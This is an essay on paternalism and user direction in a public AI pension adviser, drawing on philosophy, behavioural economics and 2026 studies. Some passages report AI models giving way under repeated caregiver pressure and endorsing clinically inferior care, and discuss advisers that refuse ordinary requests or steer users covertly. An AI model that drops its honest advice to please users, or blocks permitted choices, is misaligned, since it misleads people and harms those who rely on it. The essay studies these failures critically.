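The condition about reasons separates paternalism from protecting other people. An adviser might slow the saver down because a former spouse has a claim on the pension, or because taxpayers may have to support someone who has spent everything. These may be good reasons, but they are not paternalistic, because they do not concern the saver's own good. Officials often have both kinds of reason, and Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" in the condition is too strict for such cases.

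Interference is the hardest condition to apply. Dworkin counts lying, imposing requirements and withholding information that a person has a right to have as interference, but not putting a warning label on a cigarette packet. Economists tend to define paternalism more broadly. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) calls a policy paternalistic if someone selects it to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off. Dworkin objects that "benevolence" would describe this just as well.

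Le Grand and New (2015), in *Government Paternalism*, call an intervention paternalistic if the government intends it both to address a person's failure of judgement and to further that person's own good. Le Grand (2018), in *Future Imperfect*, explains that giving someone facts is not paternalistic because the person still does the judging.

The table applies these definitions to the whole-pot request. It assumes that the adviser acts only for the saver's good and that the saver has not asked it to.

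| What the adviser does | Dworkin | Le Grand and New | Thaler and Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the tax will be £13,946 | No | No | Yes, if it aims to change the choice |
| Recommends staged withdrawals | No | Yes, if it expects the saver to misjudge | Yes |
| Makes the saver wait a week for the instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Withholds the fact that full withdrawal is possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
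| Refuses to help with full withdrawal | Depends on the alternatives | Yes | Yes |

Refusal is the least clear case of paternalism under Dworkin's definition. A confident saver can still go to the pension company, so a refusal removes some help but not the option. For someone who reads little English and relies on the adviser to translate, a refusal comes closer to a ban. Whether a refusal is paternalistic also depends on the reason for it. GOV.UK Chat declined to discuss inheritance tax under a rule against giving advice, which is different from protecting users from their own judgement.

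### Soft and hard paternalism, means and ends

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time for a warning. Mill thought a passer-by may seize them, because they do not want to fall into the river. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed a general position from cases like this and called it soft paternalism. It permits others to intervene when a person is not acting fully voluntarily, for instance because they lack a fact, but requires them to respect a voluntary choice. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop even someone who knows the bridge is unsafe.

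A soft paternalist adviser could withhold the withdrawal form until the saver had seen the £13,946 tax bill, and would then hand it over. A hard one would keep withholding it even after that. Engelen (2018) points out in *Paternalism Revisited* that economists use the same words differently. They call steering "soft" when people can easily avoid it. A compulsory two-week wait to find out whether a fraudster is coaching the saver is soft in Feinberg's sense but fairly hard in the economists' sense.

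Means paternalism accepts a person's aims and corrects how they pursue them, while ends paternalism overrides the aims. An adviser corrects the means when it tells a saver that they can clear a £14,000 card debt without emptying the pot. It overrides an end when it holds up a withdrawal because the saver plans to spend the money on a year of travel, even though the saver accepts being poorer afterwards. Le Grand and New defend only means paternalism. They argue that evidence can show that a plan will fail to reach its goal, but no experiment can show that the goal is wrong.

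Engelen doubts that means paternalism can be separated from ends paternalism. Le Grand and New include seat-belt laws and automatic pension enrolment among their examples of means paternalism, but both could equally be ways of making people care more about safety or prudence than they do. Sunstein has conceded that if a person's end is simply for life to go well, every kind of paternalism becomes means paternalism. An adviser's designers could exploit this by assuming that every saver wants "a comfortable retirement" and treating the year of travel as a mistake about how to get one. To avoid this, they would have to work from the goal the saver stated.

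### The case for steering

The argument for a paternalistic adviser has three premises: people make predictable mistakes by their own standards, the adviser can identify those mistakes, and steering people away from them restricts their freedom only slightly. If all three are true, an adviser that only lists options allows harm it could prevent with little loss of freedom.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Thaler and Sunstein describe a study in which employees brought in statements from their retirement savings plans. Researchers showed them the range of retirement incomes they could expect from three unlabelled portfolios: their own, one that copied their colleagues' average choices and one that copied the median choices. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one. The employees rated the portfolios themselves, so the researchers did not have to decide what a good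 retirement was. Some employees may have had reasons for their original choices that a chart of incomes could not show. The Association of British Insurers' trial, which fixed the goal in advance, also supports the premise.

Le Grand and New sort such mistakes into four kinds of reasoning failure: limited technical ability, limited imagination or experience, limited willpower and limited objectivity. The saver, for example, may miscalculate the tax, fail to picture life at 80 on the state pension, spend money set aside for later, or expect to be luckier than other people.

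Whether an apparent mistake justifies intervention depends on the reason for it. Le Grand considers an 18-year-old who wants to buy cigarettes, and asks on what grounds a government agency could overrule her. If she does not know how large the risk is, the agency should tell her and leave the decision to her. If she cares less about the future than the agency thinks she should, that is her preference and the agency has no basis for calling it wrong. But if she cannot imagine what being 65 and ill would be like, she may misjudge her future wellbeing even with all the facts, and Le Grand thinks this can justify intervention. By the same reasoning, an adviser could not object to a 58-year-old saver who values next year above the years after 80, but it could if the saver had failed to imagine those years. It would be hard for the adviser to know which was the case from a few typed messages.

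That difficulty is relevant to the second premise, that the adviser can identify mistakes. Thaler and Sunstein recommend a cost-benefit analysis where planners have enough information. Otherwise, planners can use indirect signs, such as what most people pick when they have to choose explicitly, or how few opt out of an arrangement. These methods show what suits most people, but an AI adviser needs to know what suits the person it is advising.

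AI systems may get better at inferring people's underlying needs. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers people's motives from records of their computer use. It groups observations, draws conclusions from each group, and then draws broader conclusions from those. Raters found its inferences much deeper than those of an existing method (1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3), though somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72). In a second test, the researchers observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days, and the participants judged that actions based on the inferences met their underlying needs better. This evidence is modest because the trial was small, and few citizens would want a government pension service to monitor their computer use in this way.

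For the third premise, Thaler and Sunstein argue that some steering is unavoidable and that steering need not involve coercion. Even requiring people to choose for themselves steers them, because many would rather not choose. They also defend steering people more than is unavoidable. A cafeteria could put desserts in a separate area, which would help diners who want to resist them and require a short walk from those who want dessert. An adviser could similarly put the instructions for emptying a pot one screen after the instructions for taking part of it.

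In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that this is too timid. If people's decisions often defeat their own goals, Conly argues, a government would serve those goals better by preventing some of the decisions. The usual alternatives are exhortation and appeals to willpower, but Conly observes that exhortation mostly tells people what they already know. The book allows a coercive measure only if it serves people's own long-term goals, it works, its benefits exceed its costs, and no more efficient measure is available. An adviser that refuses to help with a full withdrawal would have trouble meeting the second condition, since the pension company will still pay out. Conly's argument therefore supports changing pension law better than it supports having an adviser refuse to help.

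### Who knows what is good for the saver

Mill's best-known practical argument against paternalism is that people usually know their own interests better than anyone else does. Sunstein replies that people misjudge probabilities and respond to irrelevant features of a choice, such as which food is at eye level. Both points can be true of the same saver. The adviser knows more about tax bands and the universal credit rules, while the saver knows about their own circumstances, such as rent arrears, a diagnosis or a daughter's wedding. Mill's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to overriding the saver's reasons than to correcting the saver's arithmetic.

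The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman have developed this into a broader objection. They compare paternalist officials to socialist planners, who, as Friedrich Hayek argued, could never collect the local knowledge that buyers and sellers use every day. *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2019) lists what officials would need to know: people's true preferences, how biased they are, how they already correct for their biases, how those biases interact, how people will react to being steered, how steering affects their self-control over time, and how much these vary across the population.

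A pension adviser could easily misjudge what is good for a saver. A saver may want to empty their pension pot to pay off a mortgage because they know they tend to spend money they can reach. The adviser could mistake this self-control for impulsiveness. Biases can also offset each other. A saver who is too impatient to leave money invested may also be too optimistic about investment returns, and an adviser that corrects only the optimism could make the impatience more costly.

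In a reply published by the Cato Institute, Sunstein argues that the best guide to people's true preferences is what they choose when they are well informed and reasonably free from bias, and that officials should rely on this rather than on what planners prefer. Rizzo and Whitman (2021) answer in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* that such evidence covers particular types of people in particular circumstances, and that officials cannot safely extend it to everyone else. An AI adviser can ask questions to learn more about a particular user, but it will learn only what the user is willing to mention. A saver who is ashamed of a gambling debt, for example, may say that the money is for a new kitchen.

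### How sure the adviser needs to be

Whether steering helps users on average depends partly on how likely the adviser's judgement is to be right. Suppose that steering benefits a user by *b* when the judgement is right and harms them by *c* when it is wrong. If *p* is the chance that it is right, the average benefit is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*).

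Suppose *b* is £5,000, roughly the tax that the saver avoids by spreading the withdrawals over three years, and *c* is £20,000, the possible loss to someone who needed the money at once and lost a home by waiting. The adviser then has to be right more than 80% of the time (£20,000 / £25,000 = 0.8). At exactly 80%, 80 of every 100 savers gain a total of £400,000 and the other 20 lose the same amount. If the adviser is right about 90 of them, the 100 savers gain £250,000 overall. If it is right about 70, they lose £250,000 overall, even though most of them benefit.

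The rule assumes that steering changes everyone's decision equally, as an absolute refusal would. People can ignore a recommendation, and those with urgent reasons may be more likely to do so. If it persuades 60% of the savers who would do better to wait but only 10% of those who need the money now, the break-even point falls to 40%, because few of the people the adviser misjudges follow its advice. This is a practical argument for gentle steering over refusal, and it doesn't depend on how much one values liberty. It does depend on people with good reasons resisting the advice, which the insurers' trial could not test because every participant had the same reasons.

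These calculations leave out the delay and irritation of being steered, which users bear whether or not the adviser is right. If that burden is equivalent to a £500 loss for each person, the threshold in the original example rises from 80% to 82%. More fundamentally, someone has to choose the welfare criterion that defines what counts as a gain or a loss.

### Disrespect, lost practice and capture

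Followers of Kant object to paternalism even when the adviser makes no mistakes. They hold that adults are entitled to run their own lives, and that overruling them treats them as less than rational agents, even if it leaves them richer. Mill made a related point when he wrote that a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode". *Against Paternalism*, an essay responding to Conly, argues that respecting people means taking their rights and autonomy seriously as well as caring about their welfare.

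Le Grand and New accept that steering can reduce autonomy, but they deny that autonomy should always take priority and would weigh its loss against the gain in wellbeing. Engelen adds that an adviser which helps people reach their own goals has not replaced those goals with its own. These replies work better for some methods than for others. An adviser that tells the saver "I think you should wait, because it would save you £4,054" offers a reason that the saver can reject, while one that quietly makes the form hard to find offers none. Dworkin discusses a useful test for hidden influence: whether a person who found out about it would reject it, and whether it would then stop working. If a saver would be angry to learn why the form was so hard to find, the adviser should not have hidden it.

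People also learn to make decisions by making them, an argument that Pope lists under "the developmental value of choice". In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein notes that some anti-paternalists favour "boosts", such as lessons in financial or statistical literacy, which improve people's general ability to decide. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI systems, found that in some long conversations the AI repeatedly told users what they "should" or "must" do about spending, dating and careers. The users kept asking whether their choices were okay and often adopted the AI's standards as their own. This pattern should worry designers. It shows that this kind of dependence occurs, but not that the AI caused it, since people who already doubted themselves may have sought it out.

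The argument that people learn by making their own choices is much stronger for a weekly budget than for a pension. Someone who overspends one week can do better the next, but people draw down their life savings only once, so they can't learn by practice. Some people would also rather not learn these skills. Sunstein argues that respecting people's preference not to choose is not paternalistic.

The case for steering also depends on who controls the adviser. In a passage from *Escaping Paternalism* reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020), Rizzo and Whitman predict that officials who do not know people's true preferences will rely on rules of thumb and unjustified assumptions, even when pressure groups are not manipulating them. Defenders of steering mostly accept this danger. Sunstein has written that planners may have bad incentives or biases of their own, and Le Grand (2020),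 in *Some challenges to the new paternalism*, discusses the objection that state failures could harm people as much as their original mistakes.

Well-meaning advisers can still steer people towards their own preferences. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) models "choice architects", the people who decide how to present a choice, as partly self-interested, and draws on earlier evidence that they project their own preferences onto others. In this model, a user's mistake can suit the architect if it leads the user towards the option the architect prefers. Civil servants with secure pensions may sincerely believe that everyone should keep their pension pot invested. A government that wants more money in British companies might come to agree with them, as would the pension firms that Mills proposed as partners.

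An AI adviser would be easier to capture than a telephone service. A minister has to retrain hundreds of specialists to change a telephone service's message, and some of them may object or talk to a journalist. Changing an AI adviser's message may take only one altered instruction, which takes effect in every conversation that day. Publishing the instructions and every change to them would let outsiders see bad steering, though it would not prevent it.

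### Who may define a citizen's good

Even an adviser that judged well and steered people openly would need some authority to steer them. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) ask who has the standing to define human flourishing (individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions) and by what procedure. They do not treat these as technical questions.

Parliament partly answered this question for pensions when it passed the pension freedoms, which let people withdraw their whole pension. A public AI adviser that refused to help them do so would take back some of that freedom. Parliament has also approved some steering towards saving, since employers must enrol most workers in a pension and let them opt out. A public body can reasonably claim authority to pursue goals set by legislation, but it has a much weaker claim to add its own, such as preventing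 people from spending their pensions on luxuries.

Legislation will not settle how often an adviser should repeat a warning or what it should put first. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that government specifications for AI behaviour can make sense in some public services if the objectives are transparent, someone is accountable for them, and users have a real choice. Otherwise, they see a risk of "silent paternalism". They favour written principles that the public can inspect and help to revise. In one experiment, the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked a demographically representative group of 1,000 people to draft principles for an AI model. A model trained on those principles showed less social bias and did equally well on standard benchmarks.

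The Money and Pensions Service could ask a similar panel how hard its adviser should push. The panel's answer would have more legitimacy than a product manager's preference, but a saver who disagreed with the majority would not have consented to it. Dworkin describes a philosophical response to this problem, which justifies interference if everyone would agree to it given suitable knowledge and motivation. Almost anyone might agree to an adviser that checks once whether they have seen the tax bill, but probably not everyone would agree to one that hides the form.

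### AI for long-run wellbeing

Several papers from 2026 argue that AI systems should serve people's longer-term interests even when this displeases them, and all have had to answer the charge of paternalism. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating conversational AI as a fiduciary, someone legally required to put another person's interests first. It considers a user who asks for the best vape, a question such a system might refuse to discuss on health grounds. It answers that a fiduciary advises people and respects their autonomy, and is not a "moral authority". This rules out lecturing the user, but "best interests" still needs a definition for cases where the user has heard the health warning and asks again.

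Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) object in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that training models on people's ratings favours whatever pleases them immediately. They call on providers to offer at least one widely accessible mode trained and tested for longer-term results, such as less regret and more progress towards the user's goals. Providers could do this by following up with willing users later and rewarding the kinds of conversation that turned out well. Pensions would be a hard test of this method, because a saver who is happy with a withdrawal three weeks later may regret it at 75.

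Users of this mode could choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, and a coach that challenges them. When the coach disagrees, it must give a short reason based on the user's stated goals or on evidence, and the user can overrule it or switch modes. Anderson and colleagues rely on these features to answer the charge of paternalism, but concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people and need auditing.

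Laukkonen and colleagues likewise distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". By Dworkin's definition, a coach the saver has chosen is not paternalistic. This answers the objection but gives up part of paternalism's appeal, which was the chance to help people who don't realise they need it. An overconfident saver may well pick the concierge. If the service made the coach its default to reach that saver, their consent would mean little more than that they hadn't changed a setting.

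## User direction and its limits

A saver who picks the concierge wants an adviser that does as they ask. This is difficult because a person's literal request, their goal and what they would want on reflection can call for different actions.

### Instruction, goal and considered preference

Suppose the saver writes, "I want to take all £60,000 out of my pension now, so that I can clear my £14,000 card debt." The literal instruction is to withdraw everything, but the stated goal is to clear the debt, which takes less than a quarter of the pot. An adviser cannot tell from the message what the saver's considered preference is, meaning what they would want after understanding the relevant facts and reflecting on them. Perhaps they distrust pensions because they lost money when a former employer's scheme failed. Once they understood the tax, they might still want to withdraw everything, but be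 happy to do it over three years.

| What the adviser follows | What it helps the saver do | Income tax | Position once the debt is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Withdraw £60,000 now | £13,946 | £32,054 in the bank |
| Stated goal | Take only the tax-free £15,000 | None yet | £1,000 in the bank, £45,000 invested |
| Considered preference | Withdraw £20,000 in each of three tax years | £9,000 | £37,000 in the bank by the third year |

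The instruction is the easiest of the three to follow and check. Working from the stated goal often produces a better answer, but people mention one purpose and leave out others. An adviser that considered only the debt would leave this saver with £45,000 in a product they distrust.

The considered preference matters most to the saver, but the adviser has to guess what the saver would want after reflection. An adviser that trusts its guess can override anything the saver types and still describe itself as user-directed. Economists face a similar problem when they try to reconstruct such preferences from inconsistent choices, a method called preference purification. The adviser, however, can ask the saver, "Would you still want all of it now if the tax came to £13,946?" The answer is a new, better-informed instruction that the adviser can follow without guessing.

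### Sovereignty, consequences and opportunity

Economists use the term "consumer sovereignty" for the idea that people's own choices, rather than an official's view of their needs, should decide what they get. A grocer sells butter without asking why the customer wants it, and on this view a free public service should show its users at least as much respect.

But a choice carries less authority when the person is mistaken about what they are choosing. Suppose the saver expects £60,000 to arrive in the bank, and the adviser drafts the request without mentioning the tax. The saver gets £46,054, and the adviser has helped only by luck, if the saver would have gone ahead anyway. So a user-directed adviser has to volunteer at least the facts that show a request will not produce what the user evidently expects. If the saver already knows about the tax and asks again, the adviser helps by doing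 the paperwork.

Another argument for user direction is that users live with the results. The saver pays the tax and has to manage on what is left, which gives them both a claim to decide and a reason to take care. But some of the cost falls on taxpayers or on a partner who was counting on the pension. The argument fails altogether when people ask on someone else's behalf, as adult children often do when they sort out a parent's benefits, because the parent bears the consequences of the child's instructions.

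The British economist Robert Sugden defends a more radical version of user direction in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). Behavioural economists have found that people's preferences shift with framing and mood, and many concluded that policy should serve the preferences people would have if they reasoned without error. Sugden doubts that such preferences exist, and he sees no good reason to suppose that each person has a consistent, rational agent inside them, hidden by psychological mistakes.

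Sugden therefore judges institutions by the opportunities they give people. A set of options is better for a person than another if it contains everything in the other set plus something else the person might want. This opportunity criterion does not require the person's wants to be consistent, and it gives public bodies no grounds for correcting them. Sugden addresses the argument to citizens, who might agree on rules that benefit all of them, rather than to a planner who manages citizens for their own good.

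The pension freedoms do well by this criterion because they let savers take cash while still allowing them to buy an annuity. An adviser also does well when it finds the right form or explains staged withdrawals to someone who had never heard of them, since people cannot use an option they do not know about. Warning a saver about tax removes no options, but refusing to help does remove an option, at least for a saver who cannot manage the process alone.

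The criterion is harder to apply to the withdrawal itself, because emptying the pot at 58 leaves the same person with fewer options at 70. Sugden answers that responsible people treat their past and future choices as their own and do not ask for protection from them. Many people do see themselves that way, but others have broken enough resolutions to want fewer options when they are tempted. The criterion is also little help in answering a saver who asks, "What would you do?", because that saver already has every option and wants help choosing one.

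### Deference and sycophancy

A user-directed adviser should let the user decide what it does, but not what it reports as true. If a saver says "I've decided, please draft the letter", the adviser should draft it. If the saver adds "It's the best thing to do, isn't it?", the adviser should still draft the letter, but answer the question honestly. A sycophantic adviser lets the user decide both. This is the typical failure of user-directed design, because a system that tries to satisfy users can easily learn to do so by agreeing with them.

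Training on people's ratings contributes to the problem, because people tend to rate agreement highly. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that fits this explanation. People with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, rated replies to posts from an online forum about self-discipline. They rated the replies of OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more sycophantic than those of its successor, GPT-5, but preferred them on every other measure.

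### Caregivers who press for worse treatment

Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, measured how far models give way when a user keeps asking for worse care. They built 450 cases from clinical guidelines and professional reference works, 150 each on older people, children and animals. In each case, a caregiver consulted a model playing the doctor or vet, and there was a recommended course of care and a clinically inferior alternative.

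A second model played the caregiver for up to five exchanges. The researchers kept the medical facts fixed and varied the caregiver's behaviour across 13 conditions. In three conditions, the caregiver had no particular personality and either expressed no preference, asked for the inferior care or asked for the recommended care. The other ten used five personas, each with and without a preference for the inferior care. One persona stressed practical constraints, one appealed to values, one sought validation, one claimed to know the patient best, and one expressed fear or guilt.

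For each model, the researchers took the cases in which its first answer to a neutral question was appropriate. They then calculated the percentage of these cases in which it gave inappropriate advice by the fifth reply. Another model served as the judge.

| Model | No preference | Persona only | Asks for inferior care | Persona and asks for inferior care | Asks for recommended care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
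| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 6.0% | 33.9% | 38.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 6.3% | 32.7% | 35.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 20.2% | 44.4% | 51.2% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 22.9% | 70.2% | 62.8% | 20.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 34.4% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 26.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 46.1% | 74.9% | 83.3% | 38.0% |

Failure rates depended much more on what caregivers asked for than on how they spoke. A preference for inferior care raised the failure rate by 10 to 51 percentage points over neutral conversation, while a persona alone raised it by 2 to 7. Some failures were not sycophancy, since Kimi K2.5 gave inappropriate advice in more than a quarter of its cases even without pressure from the caregiver.

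Most failures came after the first reply, so an evaluator who tested only single answers would have missed them. With a caregiver who wanted the inferior care, Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 7.1% of cases at first and in 42.0% after one follow-up message. Single-answer tests would also miss a pension adviser that stated the £13,946 clearly in its first reply but called the withdrawal sensible by its fourth.

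Of the five personas, the caregiver who stressed practical constraints and asked for the inferior care produced the highest failure rate in every model, reaching 65.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This persona's requests are also the hardest to dismiss. A daughter who cannot lift her father needs a plan she can carry out, and second-best care may be better than ideal care that nobody provides. The judge accepted clinically established alternatives, but some responses counted as failures may still have been reasonable compromises.

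The researchers also used 112 of the cases about older people to compare requests from patients with requests from their adult children. The preference for inferior care raised the failure rate by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference small enough to be chance. The models therefore deferred about as much to the children as to the patients, who would bear the consequences. When a caregiver pressed for inferior care, the models asked about the patient's preferences, or recommended checking them, in only 12.6% of the replies where they first went wrong.

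These rates do not measure how often real advisers harm real patients. The simulated caregivers kept to their assigned preference throughout, which many people would not do. The automatic judge may also have been too severe. Two medical trainees who reviewed a sample of the conversations also found more failures under pressure, but the increases were 20.0 and 16.7 points, compared with 46.7 for the judge on the matched cases.

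The measure also groups replies that endorsed the inferior care with replies that permitted it while still objecting, since either could count as a failure. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5 offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, but kept its clinical objections. That is a serious fault when the patient is a baby, but an adviser that did the same for a competent adult who understood the risks might only be respecting informed consent.

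Instructions help only partly. Mishra and colleagues told the models to put the patient's care first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes. In cases about children where the caregiver had both a persona and a preference for inferior care, the failure rate fell from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A public body that adds "do not simply agree with the user" to its adviser's instructions should expect a similarly partial improvement, and should test the adviser with users who keep pressing for what they want.

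### Advisers who share the user's reasons

An experiment by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (November 2026), suggests that whether an adviser drives users away by disagreeing with them depends on how it disagrees. The researchers recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain and measured their values with a 21-item questionnaire. The participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each setting two values against each other, and saw replies from three AI advisers.

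One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for a work presentation. If someone scored higher on caring for others than on achievement, the researchers treated the party as the choice that fit their values. The first adviser recommended the party because being there shows care. The second also recommended it, but because going would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend over many years means not overextending oneself. Each adviser followed the same pattern in all eight dilemmas.

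When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision, participants chose the third kind, which shared their reasons but recommended the other option, 40% of the time. They chose the adviser that matched both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. The 40% share was reliably higher than either of the others, but the remaining 60% of choices went to advisers that recommended the option the participant's values favoured.

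The preference did not carry over to new tasks. Participants next considered whether to consult the same advisers, let them draft a message or let them act, without seeing the advisers' responses. The balance between the adviser that matched only on reasons and the one that matched on both counts shifted by 12.9 points towards the one that matched on both, and no adviser had a reliable lead. The share of people who wanted no adviser rose as the adviser's role grew, from 12% for consulting to 27% for drafting and 38% for acting. The cleanest comparison is between consulting and acting, because they used the same six situations, while drafting used different ones.

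For a public adviser, the result weakens the argument that users will accept only advice that agrees with them. An adviser could tell the saver, "You want to be free of debt, and you can do that without emptying the pot." This uses the saver's own reason to recommend a different action. The increase in refusals suggests a need for more caution about letting the same adviser submit the form.

The experiment does not justify overruling users. Participants chose between advisers, but Park and colleagues did not measure whether participants changed their minds or made better decisions. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so some participants may have picked the third adviser because they agreed with its recommendation. The dilemmas had no correct answer, but part of the pension question is arithmetic. A public service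 that reasoned from its users' values would also have to ask about them first, which many people would find odd on a pensions website.

### Letting users choose how much steering they get

If people differ in how much challenge they want, the adviser could let them decide. Sunstein and others use the term "active choosing" for asking people to make an explicit choice instead of giving them a default. Before it answers the whole-pot request, the adviser might ask, "Shall I just help with this, point out any problems first, or try to talk you out of it?" Answering takes the saver a few seconds, but the question would annoy someone who only wants to know when the tax year ends, so the adviser should ask it only when the answer could matter.

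Users could also leave instructions for their future selves. The saver might write, "If I ever ask to take out more than £20,000 in a year, make me wait a week and remind me why I said this." When the adviser later makes them wait, it is following their instruction, although they may be annoyed at the time.

The two instructions can conflict. Suppose that in March the saver receives an eviction notice and wants the money today. The January instruction did not anticipate this, and an adviser that enforced it would defeat its purpose. British gamblers can bar themselves from online betting through GAMSTOP, which does not let them back in before the period they chose has ended. Such strictness is easier to defend for gambling because hardly anyone urgently needs to place a bet. For a pension, an advance instruction should have an end date and an exception for new facts.

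One objection to user direction is that the people who most need protection will turn it off, like the overconfident saver who picks the concierge. Someone under pressure from a fraudster may select whatever setting the fraudster recommends. Some evidence suggests that people avoid demanding advisers. In a survey of 148 undergraduates by Kumar and colleagues, many preferred to discuss a personal problem with a friend-like AI or an ordinary chatbot rather than one that acted as a coach. Their preferences varied with their well-being and their trust in AI, but the survey does not show that the students who would have gained most from the coach were the ones who avoided it.

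Some people do know their own weaknesses. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported a trial in which a bank in the Philippines offered customers an account that locked their savings until a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid no extra interest, yet 28% of those offered the account opened one. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open one. The account therefore reached some of the people it was meant for, but most customers declined it.

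A public adviser can reduce the problem by limiting what the setting controls. Users could turn off recommendations and repeated warnings, but the adviser would still state the tax bill once and ask whether a stranger suggested the withdrawal. It could also invite people to choose their setting during a routine visit, well before they want the money. Some savers will still first use the service when they are in a hurry to withdraw, which is a bad time to choose a setting. The choice adds little for them, so most of their protection has to come from the features nobody can switch off.

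### Autonomy in AI companies' published rules

A public body that builds on a commercial model also inherits its developer's rules about how far to follow users. OpenAI (2025) set out its rules in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The company aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. To avoid paternalism, it makes as many rules as possible into defaults that users can override, sometimes implicitly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits. None of the listed changes alters how far the model should defer to an adult's decision.

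OpenAI tells its models to consider the wording of an instruction, the intent behind it and the user's long-term goals, but not to pursue goals that the user has not stated or implied. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the models may also assume that users have a weak preference for things such as truth and self-actualisation. This is a minimal version of a considered preference, and any contrary instruction overrides it. Like a conscientious employee, a model may object when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. It should ask for confirmation before taking a step that could have serious consequences and may be based on a mistake.

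Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) strikes a similar balance and separates a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them. *Glossary*, an unofficial guide to the constitution, summarises autonomy as people's right to make "their own informed decisions" about matters within their own life and purview. The word "informed" would justify telling the saver about the tax, and "purview" would exclude a caregiver's decision about someone else's treatment. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh their welfare but generally lean towards their autonomy. The companies differ more in method. OpenAI ranks instructions in a detailed order of authority, while Anthropic prefers broad principles that the model applies with judgement, and keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes cases.

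Under either set of rules, a model left to its defaults would probably tell the saver about the £13,946, perhaps suggest staged withdrawals, and then help with the letter. The caregiver study shows, however, that models do not always behave as their developers intend. The organisation that deploys the model can also change the defaults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told the model to give a school pupil hints rather than solutions, and the model should keep doing so even when the pupil orders it to ignore that instruction and solve the problem. A pensions service could use the same authority to make its adviser withhold the withdrawal instructions, and a saver who objected would have to raise it with the service.

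## Which preferences count when people choose inconsistently

All three kinds of adviser rely on some idea of what the user wants. Even the paternalistic one usually claims to serve the wishes the user would have after thinking more clearly. But it is hard to know what a saver wants if they give one answer in January and another in March.

Small changes in a question can shift people's choices a good deal. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which students put a value on a coffee mug. Students who chose between the mug and cash valued it at a median of $3.12. Those who received the mug first and then named a selling price valued it at a median of $7.12, although both groups could leave with the same things. In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely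 to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Psychologists can explain both results, but their explanations do not establish whether the mug is worth $3.12 or $7.12 to a student, or which snack the worker really wants.

### A choice that reverses with time

Suppose someone can have £100 on date 1 or £120 on date 2. They are present-biased, meaning they give extra weight to whatever they can have immediately. In the standard model, they multiply the value of everything later by a fraction, β. Let β be 0.7, with no other discounting.

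| When the person chooses | Value of £100 on date 1 | Value of £120 on date 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date 0 | 70 | 84 | Wait for £120 |
| Date 1 | 100 | 84 | Take £100 |

On date 0 both payments are in the future, so β reduces them by the same proportion and the person prefers the larger one. On date 1 the £100 is available immediately, so it keeps its full value, and the person would wait only for more than £142.86 (£100 divided by 0.7). *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews studies that found present bias in how people schedule tasks, manage money and keep to medical treatment.

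The saver's preference for withdrawing the whole pot can reverse in the same way. In March they can have £46,054 after tax, or split the withdrawal and receive £25,054 now and £25,054 after 6 April. If β is 0.7 and the saver spends money as it arrives, the split is worth £42,592 to them in March, so they empty the pot. In January all of these payments would still have been in the future, so the saver would have reduced both totals, £50,108 and £46,054, by 30% and planned to split the withdrawal.

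If a saver means to leave the cash in a bank account, they get no earlier enjoyment from it, so present bias would not explain their hurry to take it. They may distrust the pension company or have a bill to pay.

### Bernheim and Rangel's relation P*

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to judge what is better for a person from their choices alone, without guessing at hidden objectives.

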